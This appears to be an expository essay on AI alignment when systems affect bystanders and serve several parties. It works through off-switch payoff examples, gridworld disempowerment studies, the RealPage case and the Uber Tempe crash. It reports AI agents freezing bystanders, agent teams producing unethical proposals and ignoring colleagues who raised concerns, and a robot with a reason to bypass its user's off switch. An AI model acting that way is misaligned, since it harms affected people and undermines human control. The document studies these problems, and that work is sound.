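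The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to prove the logical claim without these experiments. Suppose two rival firms each have a perfectly loyal assistant, and each firm profits by skipping a costly safety test whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither skipped it. If the assistants cannot make a binding agreement, both will skip the test and leave both firms worse off, even though each assistant is aligned with its own firm. Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether real assistants would find a way to bind themselves, and theorems about one human and one robot don't help answer that question.

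Großmann also describes a kind of harm that requires no rivalry between machines. Many public bodies rely on comments, applications and legal filings taking time to write, and AI assistants remove that constraint. Thousands of people can each ask an assistant for a legitimate document and get what they wanted, but together the documents can overwhelm the officials who have to read them and who are not users of any of those assistants.

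## People the system affects but does not serve

No assistant works on behalf of the officials who have to read the AI-written documents, and the hours they lose count only if some user happens to care about them. Anyone checking whether a two-agent result covers a real deployment should start by listing the people who, like these officials, are affected by the system but are not its principals (the people or organizations it acts for).

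A system can affect more people than its product description suggests. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from ordinary workplaces. A manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, so her team struggles to find a time to meet. A developer's coding assistant suggests an infrastructure change that breaks other developers' work. A nurse's robot gets in a patient's way. Rooms, corridors and shared software are limited, so helping one person use them can leave less for everyone else, even if the assistant has no bug or bad motive. One way to identify the people affected is to list whatever the system uses up, moves or sets a price on, and ask who else depends on it.

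### A bystander in the off-switch game

One change to the earlier off-switch example shows why the list matters. The robot's action is still worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. Now add a bystander, someone the system affects but does not serve, who loses 12 whenever the action runs. The expected values are these:

| The robot's choice | User | Bystander | Total |
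|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the user | 6 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | 2.8 | −12 | −9.2 |

If the robot waits, the user allows the action 60% of the time, so the bystander expects to lose 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. The theorem about deference still holds because the user's payoffs haven't changed. The incentive to defer is still 3.2, and a robot that shares her payoff still waits. Yet for the two people together, deferring to her is worse than switching off, because she allows the action when it is worth 10 to her and the bystander loses 12. This happens even though the robot has not misread her and she has made no mistake.

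If the bystander loses some other amount $L$, waiting is worth 0.6 × (10 − $L$) in total, which beats switching off only when $L$ is below 10. Waiting beats acting at once for any loss, by 3.2 + 0.4$L$. The user's veto therefore protects the bystander somewhat, but only by accident, because it stops the action when the user dislikes it for her own reasons. In this example, a result that favors asking the human over bypassing her still holds when a harmed bystander is added, but a result that favors asking over staying off may not.

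The user might refuse out of concern for the bystander, but in this example she would do so only if she gave the bystander's losses more than five-sixths of the weight she gives her own gains. At 80%, she would still allow the action, because 10 − 0.8 × 12 = 0.4.

### Aligned with whom

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, even if this harms other people. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The robot that waits in the example is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

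Their best illustration considers the same software in two cases. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. Testing the software would not reveal which case applies. Mark can fix the first problem with a better objective, but the second needs someone with authority over him.

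The two standards differ over externalities. Korinek and Balwit say an AI system creates an externality when it affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. They would accept some externalities, since a system that creates a great deal of value may still be worth having even if it displaces some jobs, as long as somebody weighs the losses.

How to weigh the two people's payoffs is a separate choice. The table above uses the utilitarian rule, which adds them and so assumes that a point means the same to each person. The rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls counts only the payoff of whoever ends up worst off. Both rules favor switching off when the loss is 12. When the loss is 5, waiting is worth 3 in total, so the utilitarian rule favors waiting, but the Rawlsian rule still favors switching off because the bystander expects to lose 3. A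 claim that a system is "good overall" is therefore incomplete without the rule used to weigh the payoffs.

After listing the people a system affects, an assessor also needs to decide which of their losses are wrongs. When a company's AI system improves its products, its competitors lose customers. Korinek and Balwit count this as a large negative externality but still call the system aligned at the level of society, because society's norms allow companies to compete within the law. They accept that no society ranks every possible outcome, so they define a system as socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings on which people generally agree, such as those that favor saving lives or not discriminating against minorities. An assessor can apply this test, but it is lenient, because when people disagree about a harm, the system passes no matter what it does.

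In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a similar complaint about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Kolt argues that researchers have traditionally treated alignment as "single-single", meaning that one agent reliably pursues one person's goals. But an agent told to run an online shop might satisfy its owner while unfairly charging customers different prices or buying goods that do serious environmental damage.

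Kolt supports the argument with the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Much of this support concerns agents with several principals, such as a trustee who must treat all the beneficiaries of a trust impartially, so it doesn't fit a bystander, to whom the agent owes no loyalty. A more relevant point appears only in a footnote, where Kolt notes that agency law has long recognized that someone who can delegate will do more business and so expose the public to more risk. That applies to any assistant that makes an activity easier.

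### Measuring what a bystander loses

The loss of 12 in the off-switch example is stipulated. A real assistant rarely knows what bystanders want, so it usually has no such figure. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how much control a bystander has over what happens next, which doesn't require knowing her goals.

Their measure is *empowerment*, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the future:

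$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A) = I(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s).$$

Here $i$ is the person, $s$ the present state, $\pi_A$ the assistant's policy and $H$ the number of steps ahead. The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which is how much the person's actions $A^i$ reveal about the later state $S_H$. (Strictly, this is "effective" empowerment. The original definition takes the maximum over all the ways the person might choose her actions.)

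Suppose a person on an open floor steps in one of four directions at random. Each direction leads to a different square, so her choice determines where she ends up, and her empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, two of her four choices leave her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If something freezes her in place, every choice has the same result and her empowerment is zero.

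Earlier researchers studying AI side effects mostly asked whether an assistant breaks things or makes some states of the world unreachable. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can stay reachable while a person loses control over it. If an assistant opens a door only when the user needs it open, the room behind it is still reachable, but a bystander's own actions no longer determine whether she gets in.

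To cover a whole episode, they add up a person's empowerment at each step, discounting later steps, and write the expected sum as $J_i^E(\pi_A)$. They then compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ in the same surroundings. The *bystander disempowerment* that the trained assistant causes is

$$D_B = J_B^E(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B^E(\pi_A),$$

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

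Their main theorem, Theorem 4.3, gives a sufficient condition. Call an action a *local tradeoff* if, compared with the reference assistant's behavior, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would, with later steps counting for less. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander could gain from every other difference between the two assistants. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

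$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}.$$

With invented values of $\eta = 5$, $\delta_B = 0.4$ and $\epsilon_{\text{out}} = 1.5$, the bystander loses at least 2 and recovers at most 1.5, so she ends up at least 0.5 worse off. The proof is this subtraction. It doesn't use the user's gain $\delta_U$. The term $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ has to cover every offsetting effect, including changes in which situations arise, so someone who could estimate $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ might as well measure the bystander's loss directly. The theorem also doesn't show whether training will produce an assistant that favors such actions.

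### What happened in the gridworld

Yang and colleagues studied that question with simulations called Disempower-Grid. Each one puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The two simulated humans use a standard route-planning method to walk toward goal squares. Whoever reaches a goal scores a point and gets a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error over many episodes of 50 steps, and nothing in its reward refers to the bystander.

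They varied the assistant's objective and powers. Under one objective, it maximized the user's empowerment. Under the other, it helped the user reach her inferred goal, which is closer to an assistance game. Its powers ranged from pushing boxes next to it to moving any box on the grid and freezing the bystander for three steps. For each level of power, they generated 100 random layouts and counted those in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant acting at random.

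| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 96% comes from the bottom row, where the layouts and the assistant's powers are the same and only the objective differs. The choice of objective made no statistically significant difference in the top two rows, but it mattered once the assistant could rearrange the whole grid. Giving the assistant more power did not always increase harm. Among assistants that maximized the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they no longer had to stand next to a box to move it.

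To explain the gap in the bottom row, Yang and colleagues hypothesize that an assistant working toward the user's goal may treat the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing her. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes a bystander who wanders at random, so an assistant trained on it would have less to gain from stopping her. This hypothesis fits what they saw in the worst layouts, where the assistant froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user.

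In other layouts, the problems were less obvious. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stayed on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the episode. Another moved boxes to make a narrow gap and then stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have freed her, but it learned to leave the box in place because the user never needed that corner.

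The last case shows that the result depends heavily on the reference assistant. A randomly acting assistant will sometimes move the box by luck, so leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. Someone who thinks an assistant should at least not make outsiders worse off would want to compare against having no assistant, which could give quite different rates of disempowerment.

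The middling percentages, 43% and 49%, are also weak evidence of systematic harm, because the definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant whose side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to hurt her would score about 50%. A rate of 96% is hard to explain that way. None of the figures estimates how often real assistants harm bystanders, since the program that generates the layouts is designed to start the user in a spot where boxes can trap her.

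The estimate of empowerment also differs from its definition. The formula depends on the assistant's actual policy, but the estimation procedure tries each possible first move for the person, lets everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and records where she ends up. It therefore measures how much room the assistant has left her so far, but not how the assistant would respond to her next move.

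The bystander follows a fixed program, so the experiments can't show how people would respond. A colleague who keeps finding the meeting rooms full might book earlier, complain to the manager or get a scheduling assistant of her own. Booking earlier or complaining could reduce the harm, but a second assistant could start to compete with the first for rooms. She might also give up holding meetings, a serious loss that a measure of available moves would not detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether disempowerment would persist if bystanders adapted.

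A simulation of a bystander cannot show whether the real person minds being affected. Empowerment measures how many options a person has, but she can lose options she never wanted, and she can be harmed without losing any, for example by being secretly filmed. An assessor could use the measure to find people to add to the list of those affected, but an unchanged score is not a reason to remove anyone from it.

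### Putting the bystander into the objective

The most direct repair is to give the assistant an objective that includes both people. Yang and colleagues tried this with *joint empowerment*, which adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. They used 110 layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Switching to the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

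Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward fell significantly while the bystander's rose. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did much better than with a random assistant, so the user still got help, but less of it. The researchers leave open whether the tradeoff is worth making, and note that no fact settles how much weight each person should get.

Joint empowerment requires information about what the bystander can do and how her actions change the world, though not about her goals. On a small grid with one bystander, this is a short list of moves. In an office or on a street, the assistant would need such a list for everyone nearby, which Yang and colleagues concede may be unrealistic.

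The repair also gives up a guarantee. Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper requires the robot and the user to have exactly the same payoff, and they no longer do once the robot counts a bystander's as well. This is harmless when the bystander loses 12, because the robot switches itself off. But if the bystander instead *gains* 12 whenever the action runs, waiting is worth 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 in total, while acting at once is worth 2.8 + 12 = 14.8. The robot does better by bypassing the user, because she would block the action when it gave her a loss of 8, even though the bystander would gain 12. An assistant that cares about everybody can have a reason to ignore the off switch, which the original theorem rules out. A designer who wants both properties has to impose the user's veto as a separate rule.

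### Paying for the harm

Economists usually deal with externalities by changing what people pay, so that a self-interested decision-maker has a reason to take outsiders into account. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies this in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which actions earn rewards and change the state of the world. One party acts, and the other bears the consequences and can offer to pay the first party for particular actions. Helou calls the second party the "principal", the economic term for whoever offers the incentives, but here it is in the bystander's position. This arrangement subsidizes good behavior but does not charge the acting party for damage.

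Helou's mechanism has two phases. In the first, the affected party learns the smallest payment that will get the other to take a given action $a$ in a given state $s$:

$$\tau_s^*(a) = \max_{a'}\,\big(Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\big)_+,$$

where $Q$ is the acting party's expected long-run reward from an action. The payment just makes up for what that party gives up by not taking its favorite action. The affected party finds the amount by trial: it offers a sum over many episodes, sees how often the other accepts, and raises or lowers the offer. In the second phase it uses these prices to steer behavior, while a learning algorithm works out which actions are worth paying for.

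Helou proves that the total welfare lost to mistakes then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the acting party learns to respond well to its own payoffs, including the payments, and that every state recurs often enough for the trials to work. Helou cites earlier results in which no mechanism achieves this guarantee without some restriction on how the paid party responds, and a model in which that party can deliberately mislead the payer.

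The accompanying simulation is much simpler than the theorem. An agent travels along a line and can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that cleans up some of the pollution. Without a subsidy, it nearly always goes fast. When the affected party offers a flat subsidy for the detour, pollution falls and total welfare rises. Helou set the subsidy in advance to match the cost of the detour, so the simulation shows that payments can work but doesn't test the method for finding them.

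In the off-switch example, the bystander could offer the user 10 to leave the action off whenever it is worth 10 to the user. The bystander would then lose 10 instead of 12, the user would do as well as before, and the expected total would rise from −1.2 to zero. But this works only if the bystander can see which case has come up, and in the off-switch game only the user can. With a standing offer of 10, the bystander would pay every time, even when the user would have refused the action anyway. That is more than the 7.2 the bystander expects to lose by doing nothing, and a smaller offer would not stop the action when it is worth 10 to the user. Helou's model avoids this problem because both parties observe the state.

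A charge on the user reverses who pays. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes where a total ban would be excessive, and add that the revenue can go to the people harmed. These are the expected results in the example:

| Repair | User | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the robot waits for the user | 6 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Bystander pays the user 10 to refrain, and can see when it is needed | 6 | −6 | 0 |
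| User pays 12 whenever the action runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The action is off limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same total, but in the first of them the victim pays. That arrangement also requires the victim to know about the harm, have the money and be able to deal with whoever causes it. Ten thousand people who each lose a little would have to organize before they could offer anything. A charge moves the burden to the user, but setting it at the right level requires an estimate of the bystander's loss. Legal liability, which Kolt favors, is a charge that comes after the event, when a court can look at the damage. A ban requires the least knowledge, only that the harm outweighs the benefit. If that judgment is wrong because the loss is 5 instead of 12, the ban forgoes an expected total of 3.

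### Rent-setting software

The American company RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents. Renters are parties to the leases and pay the resulting rents, but they have no say in choosing or instructing the software.

The US government sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the case. RealPage's software recommends rents using models that predict how likely prospective tenants are to apply for an apartment and existing tenants are to renew. According to the department, two of the products also drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases and occupancy projections. The government alleges in its complaint that landlords unlawfully shared this information through RealPage and used the software to align their prices, and that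 built-in rules called "guardrails" tended to push rents above what a competitive market would produce.

These remain allegations. In November 2025, the government and RealPage proposed a settlement that includes no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing (LegalTech Monitor, 2025). It needs a court's approval, and the Justice Department's July *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, still refers to the RealPage judgment as not yet entered. RealPage agreed to follow the terms in the meantime.

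Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny all wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, the court "has not decided who is right or wrong" (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Other cases continue. A group of states maintains that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not resolve their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), and a judge has postponed the trial in the District of Columbia's suit (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

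The record shows that the software served landlords and that tenants paid the rents, but not that the software raised those rents unlawfully. Even if every allegation were true, the software could have behaved correctly under a two-agent model with a landlord as the human, because it would have learned what she wanted and helped her get it. Under one term of the proposed settlement, RealPage must let landlords reject a recommended price. This protects the user's veto, but a landlord has much less reason to use it when a rent is bad only for the tenant than when it is bad for her business.

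Adding up everyone's gains and losses might not reveal the problem either. If a rent goes up by $100 a month, the landlord gains what the tenant loses, so the total stays the same unless the higher rent leaves the apartment empty. Competition law still restricts coordinated pricing. An assessor who recorded only the total would miss the harm the renters were suing over, so the list of affected people should show each group's losses separately.

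The rest of the proposed settlement relies mostly on prohibitions. RealPage's software may not use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. These rules restrict what the software may do for its customers and rely on competition between landlords to benefit renters. They do not require anyone to estimate what renters lost or to include renters' interests in the software's objective.

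## The organizations behind the human in the model

RealPage wrote the rent-setting software and landlords used it, but a two-agent model can represent only one of them. The human in an assistance game has several roles. The robot's objective is to satisfy her wishes, she gains or loses by what it does, and she can switch it off. Since the model contains nobody else, she is also responsible for any harm. In a commercial product, different parties usually fill these roles. A developer trains the system, a deployer puts it into use and writes many of its instructions, and a user works with it. An assessor needs to know who fills each role before relying on a two-agent result.

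Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace misalignment in AI entirely to the robot's ignorance of the human's reward function, since anyone who knew that function could program it in. This is one of the theory's founding claims, and it assumes that whoever programs the robot wants it to serve the human. The assumption holds automatically in their formal definition, because H is "a human or principal", a single party. But if a company programs the robot and someone else lives with the result, the company could know exactly what that person wants and still have a reason to program something else.

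### When the deployer holds the switch

In the off-switch example, the robot's action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and she knows which. Now suppose the robot is a shopping assistant, the action is a purchase, and a deployer earns a commission of 3 whenever the purchase goes through. The deployer also holds the switch, and never presses it because it would lose the commission.

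Waiting for approval now makes no difference to the user. The robot announces the purchase, the deployer approves it, and the user gets 2.8 on average, the same as if the robot had bought without asking.

| Who holds the switch | User | Deployer | Total | Robot's incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 6 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| The deployer | 2.8 | 3 | 5.8 | 0 |

The deployer gains 1.2 by taking the switch, and the user loses 3.2. This can happen even if the deployer knows as well as she does which purchases are bad for her, so closing the information gap would not help. The example is consistent with Theorem 1. If the deployer counts as "the human", every purchase is worth 3 to it, it rationally approves them all, and the theorem predicts an incentive of zero. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its assistant never has a reason to bypass the human, without disclosing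 that "the human" means the deployer rather than the customer.

It also matters whose payoff the robot shares, although the difference doesn't appear with these numbers. If the probabilities are swapped, so that a purchase is good for the user only 40% of the time, it is worth −0.8 to her on average. A robot that shares her payoff switches itself off, because nobody would stop a bad purchase, and she gets zero. A robot that shares the deployer's payoff goes ahead, and she loses 0.8. If she controlled the switch herself, she would gain 4. An assessor therefore has to ask both who controls the switch and whose payoff the robot shares.

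Under the original probabilities, the user could buy the switch from the deployer. Any price between 1.2 and 3.2 would leave both better off, provided she knows the deployer has it. Liability is another option. If a court makes the deployer repay the loss of 8 after every bad purchase, a deployer that can recognize bad purchases will stop them, because each one costs it 5. But a deployer that can't tell bad purchases from good ones would lose 0.2 on average by approving everything (3 − 0.4 × 8), so it would do better to close the service, which would leave the user with nothing. And if fewer than 37.5% of harmed users claim, even a well-informed deployer will keep approving bad purchases.

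These repairs all change the deployer's position and leave the robot alone. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, argues for this more generally. If a company's business model is out of line with human needs, we can hardly expect its AI to be better aligned, so people who want aligned AI should sometimes direct their demands at business models or market regulators. For the shopping assistant, that could mean paying the commission only on purchases that the customer keeps. (Users can also be the ones who spoil a deployer's plans, as when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.)

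### Aligned for whom, again

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment in a similar case. A large retailer's recommender system helps a customer order groceries quickly, which suits everyone. Late at night, it leads her to buy clearance holiday items that she doesn't need and later returns. The model includes the customer, the retailer and the recommender. Each pair's score is the degree of conflict between their goals, from 0 to 1, multiplied by the geometric mean of how much each party cares about the matter. The misalignment score is the average of the pair scores, which is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods.

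The scores for separate pairs are more informative than the average. For household goods, the recommender's goal conflicts with the retailer's at a level of 0.3 and with the customer's at 0.9. In a two-agent model, the recommender would look fairly well aligned if the human were the retailer and badly misaligned if the human were the customer. Kierans and colleagues chose these values themselves, so the scores illustrate the method and are not evidence about real shops.

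The average can also mislead when more agents are added, which Kierans and colleagues remark is easy to do for any type of agent. With 98 identical customers instead of one, the household score falls from 0.42 to about 0.02, even though the recommender treats each customer exactly as before. The score falls because the customers don't conflict with each other and most of the pairs are now pairs of customers.

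A more general account comes from LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. LaCroix argues that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, and describes three axes along which alignment can fail:

- **Objectives.** The score that the system maximizes is a poor stand-in for the real goal.
- **Information.** People cannot see or check what the system is doing, or could not assess its abilities before they relied on it.
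- **Principals.** The people with a claim on the system want different things.

In predictive policing, for example, police forces want less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests. But arrests partly reflect where police have patrolled. The software sends more officers to neighborhoods that already had many, they make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. The residents bear most of the consequences and have the least access to the data or to the people who could correct the software.

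LaCroix agrees with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an AI system has no desires of its own, but denies that information is the whole problem. A system could have a well-specified objective and be easy to inspect, yet still serve one group at another's expense. Progress on one axis can also cause trouble on another. For example, consulting more people usually makes the objective harder to write. LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis", a conjecture about how the axes interact, which holds that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider range of people. By contrast, AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, had a precise target and few parties with competing interests.

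The principals axis is useful, but LaCroix divides it awkwardly. LaCroix defines "shareholders" as everyone who creates, deploys, uses, regulates or profits from a system, and "stakeholders" as the people it affects. The shopping assistant's user and its deployer are then both shareholders, so the conflict between them falls inside a single category. LaCroix also allows anyone affected to count as a principal, which blurs the difference between a bystander and a customer the system is supposed to serve.

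### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

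The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the label changed. It never recognized her as a pedestrian, and it could not have assigned a pedestrian the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

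A two-agent model fits the inside of the car quite well. The car is the robot, and the operator is a human with a switch, since she could take control at any time by steering or braking. Two of the conditions behind Theorem 1 failed. In the off-switch game, a robot that waits announces its action, but this car relied on the operator to step in and didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Because she wasn't watching the road, her failure to intervene was also as uninformative as the weighted coin's approval.

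This diagnosis identifies a real defect, because a car should not delay braking to wait for a human who may not be looking. Uber later removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften a collision. It also changed how the software tracks and predicts pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the later software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

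The two-agent model leaves out why the last safeguard was one distracted person. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it put more test cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, so managers had reason to know about the problem. The NTSB found no sign that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed footage of the operator involved.

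Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The Tempe operation ran 40 test cars and employed 254 operators, but the group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

| Job | Who did it in Tempe |
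|---|---|
| Set the car's objective and its limits | Uber's engineers |
| Stood to gain from the tests | Uber |
| Held the switch | the operator, an Uber employee |
| Made the rules for testing | Arizona and the federal government |
| Suffered the harm | the pedestrian |

Regulators required very little. Arizona did not make companies apply before testing, and companies that tested with a person in the car did not have to file a statement that they were following the rules. The federal government invited developers to submit their own safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

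A two-agent model would include the pedestrian only as part of the car's surroundings. She was crossing illegally, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine may have impaired her judgment. It listed her conduct as a contributing factor in the crash. But her presence was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained them for such encounters.

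The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start avoiding the collision. This finding gives some support to the narrow model of car and operator. However, the agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, the state, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities. The narrow model can explain much of the last six seconds, but it leaves out most of the decisions that could prevent the next crash. The NTSB's report also doesn't determine who is legally responsible for the death, since the agency does not assign liability.

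### When the robot is an organization too

A deployer also decides how to organize its AI agents. Many companies now divide a task among several agents with different roles, so the single robot in the model can represent a group of agents that is something like a department. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still behave well when they divide the work. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments use the company's Claude models.

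The researchers compared a single agent with a team of agents built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had alleged to be unlawful. One asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The team's managers, specialists and interns, all AI agents, worked on a proposal by email. The other two tasks were programming jobs for a team of coders under a project manager. One was to build a recommender for news articles, the most popular of which tended to be false. The other was to write a policy for treating suspected sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

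For the consulting jobs, an AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well it followed principles Shen and colleagues adapted from Claude's published constitution. For the programming jobs, they ran the code and counted either clicks and false articles or costs and missed cases. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics.

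Some of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Single agents led by 2.92 points on the grader's seven-point scale with refusals included and by 2.27 without them. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also preferred the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI grader's figures for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap.

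The transcripts suggest two explanations. First, a manager agent split the work into narrow pieces, and any ethical constraint it left out of the instructions tended to disappear. For example, an agent asked only for financial projections produced just that. Second, when one agent raised a concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Review among the coders was as ineffective as the cameras in Uber's cars. An agent that had built a fairly balanced news ranker approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation.

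A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, changed the result. The figures below give the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

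The ethics gap nearly vanished in two of the three settings and did not change in the third. Better training of the individual model can therefore fix the team's behavior, but an assessor has to test the team to know whether it did. In the business columns, most of the team's commercial advantage also disappeared where the ethics gap closed. This suggests that a deployer who set up the team for that advantage has a reason to prefer the worse-behaved version.

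The finding doesn't hold for every model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-Mini was so bad at tasks such as formatting emails that its teams were less effective than a single agent. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases where a model follows its developer's rules when it works alone but not in a team, and they don't estimate how often real deployments go wrong.

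### Institutions that fill the gaps

People have long delegated work without being able to write down everything they want. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed treating a robot's reward function as an incomplete contract, one of the economic approaches to alignment that LaCroix mentions. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation.

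Human contracts work despite their gaps because institutions outside them supply the missing terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows the local customs and how a court or an employer would respond to a broken vase. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can infer what an instruction leaves out from a community's laws and norms, as the worker does.

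In an assistance game, the robot fills gaps by learning more about one person's wishes. The contract picture widens this frame because some of the answers come from a source that neither party controls, so they can go against the party who wrote the instructions. For example, consumer law might imply a term that a shopping assistant must not make purchases its customer would plainly refuse, even if the deployer wants it to. The deployer's commission is deliberate, so a robot that only got better at guessing the deployer's wishes would never discover such a term.

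The repair depends on institutions that exist and can establish what happened. LaCroix lists "non-verifiability" among the information problems, meaning that both parties may know something went wrong but neither can prove it to a court. The implied term does little for the shopper if she knows a purchase was bad for her but can't prove it. New technologies also tend to arrive before the rules that govern them. In 2018, a robot that consulted Arizona's rules on testing automated cars would have found almost nothing about how closely a company must supervise its operators.

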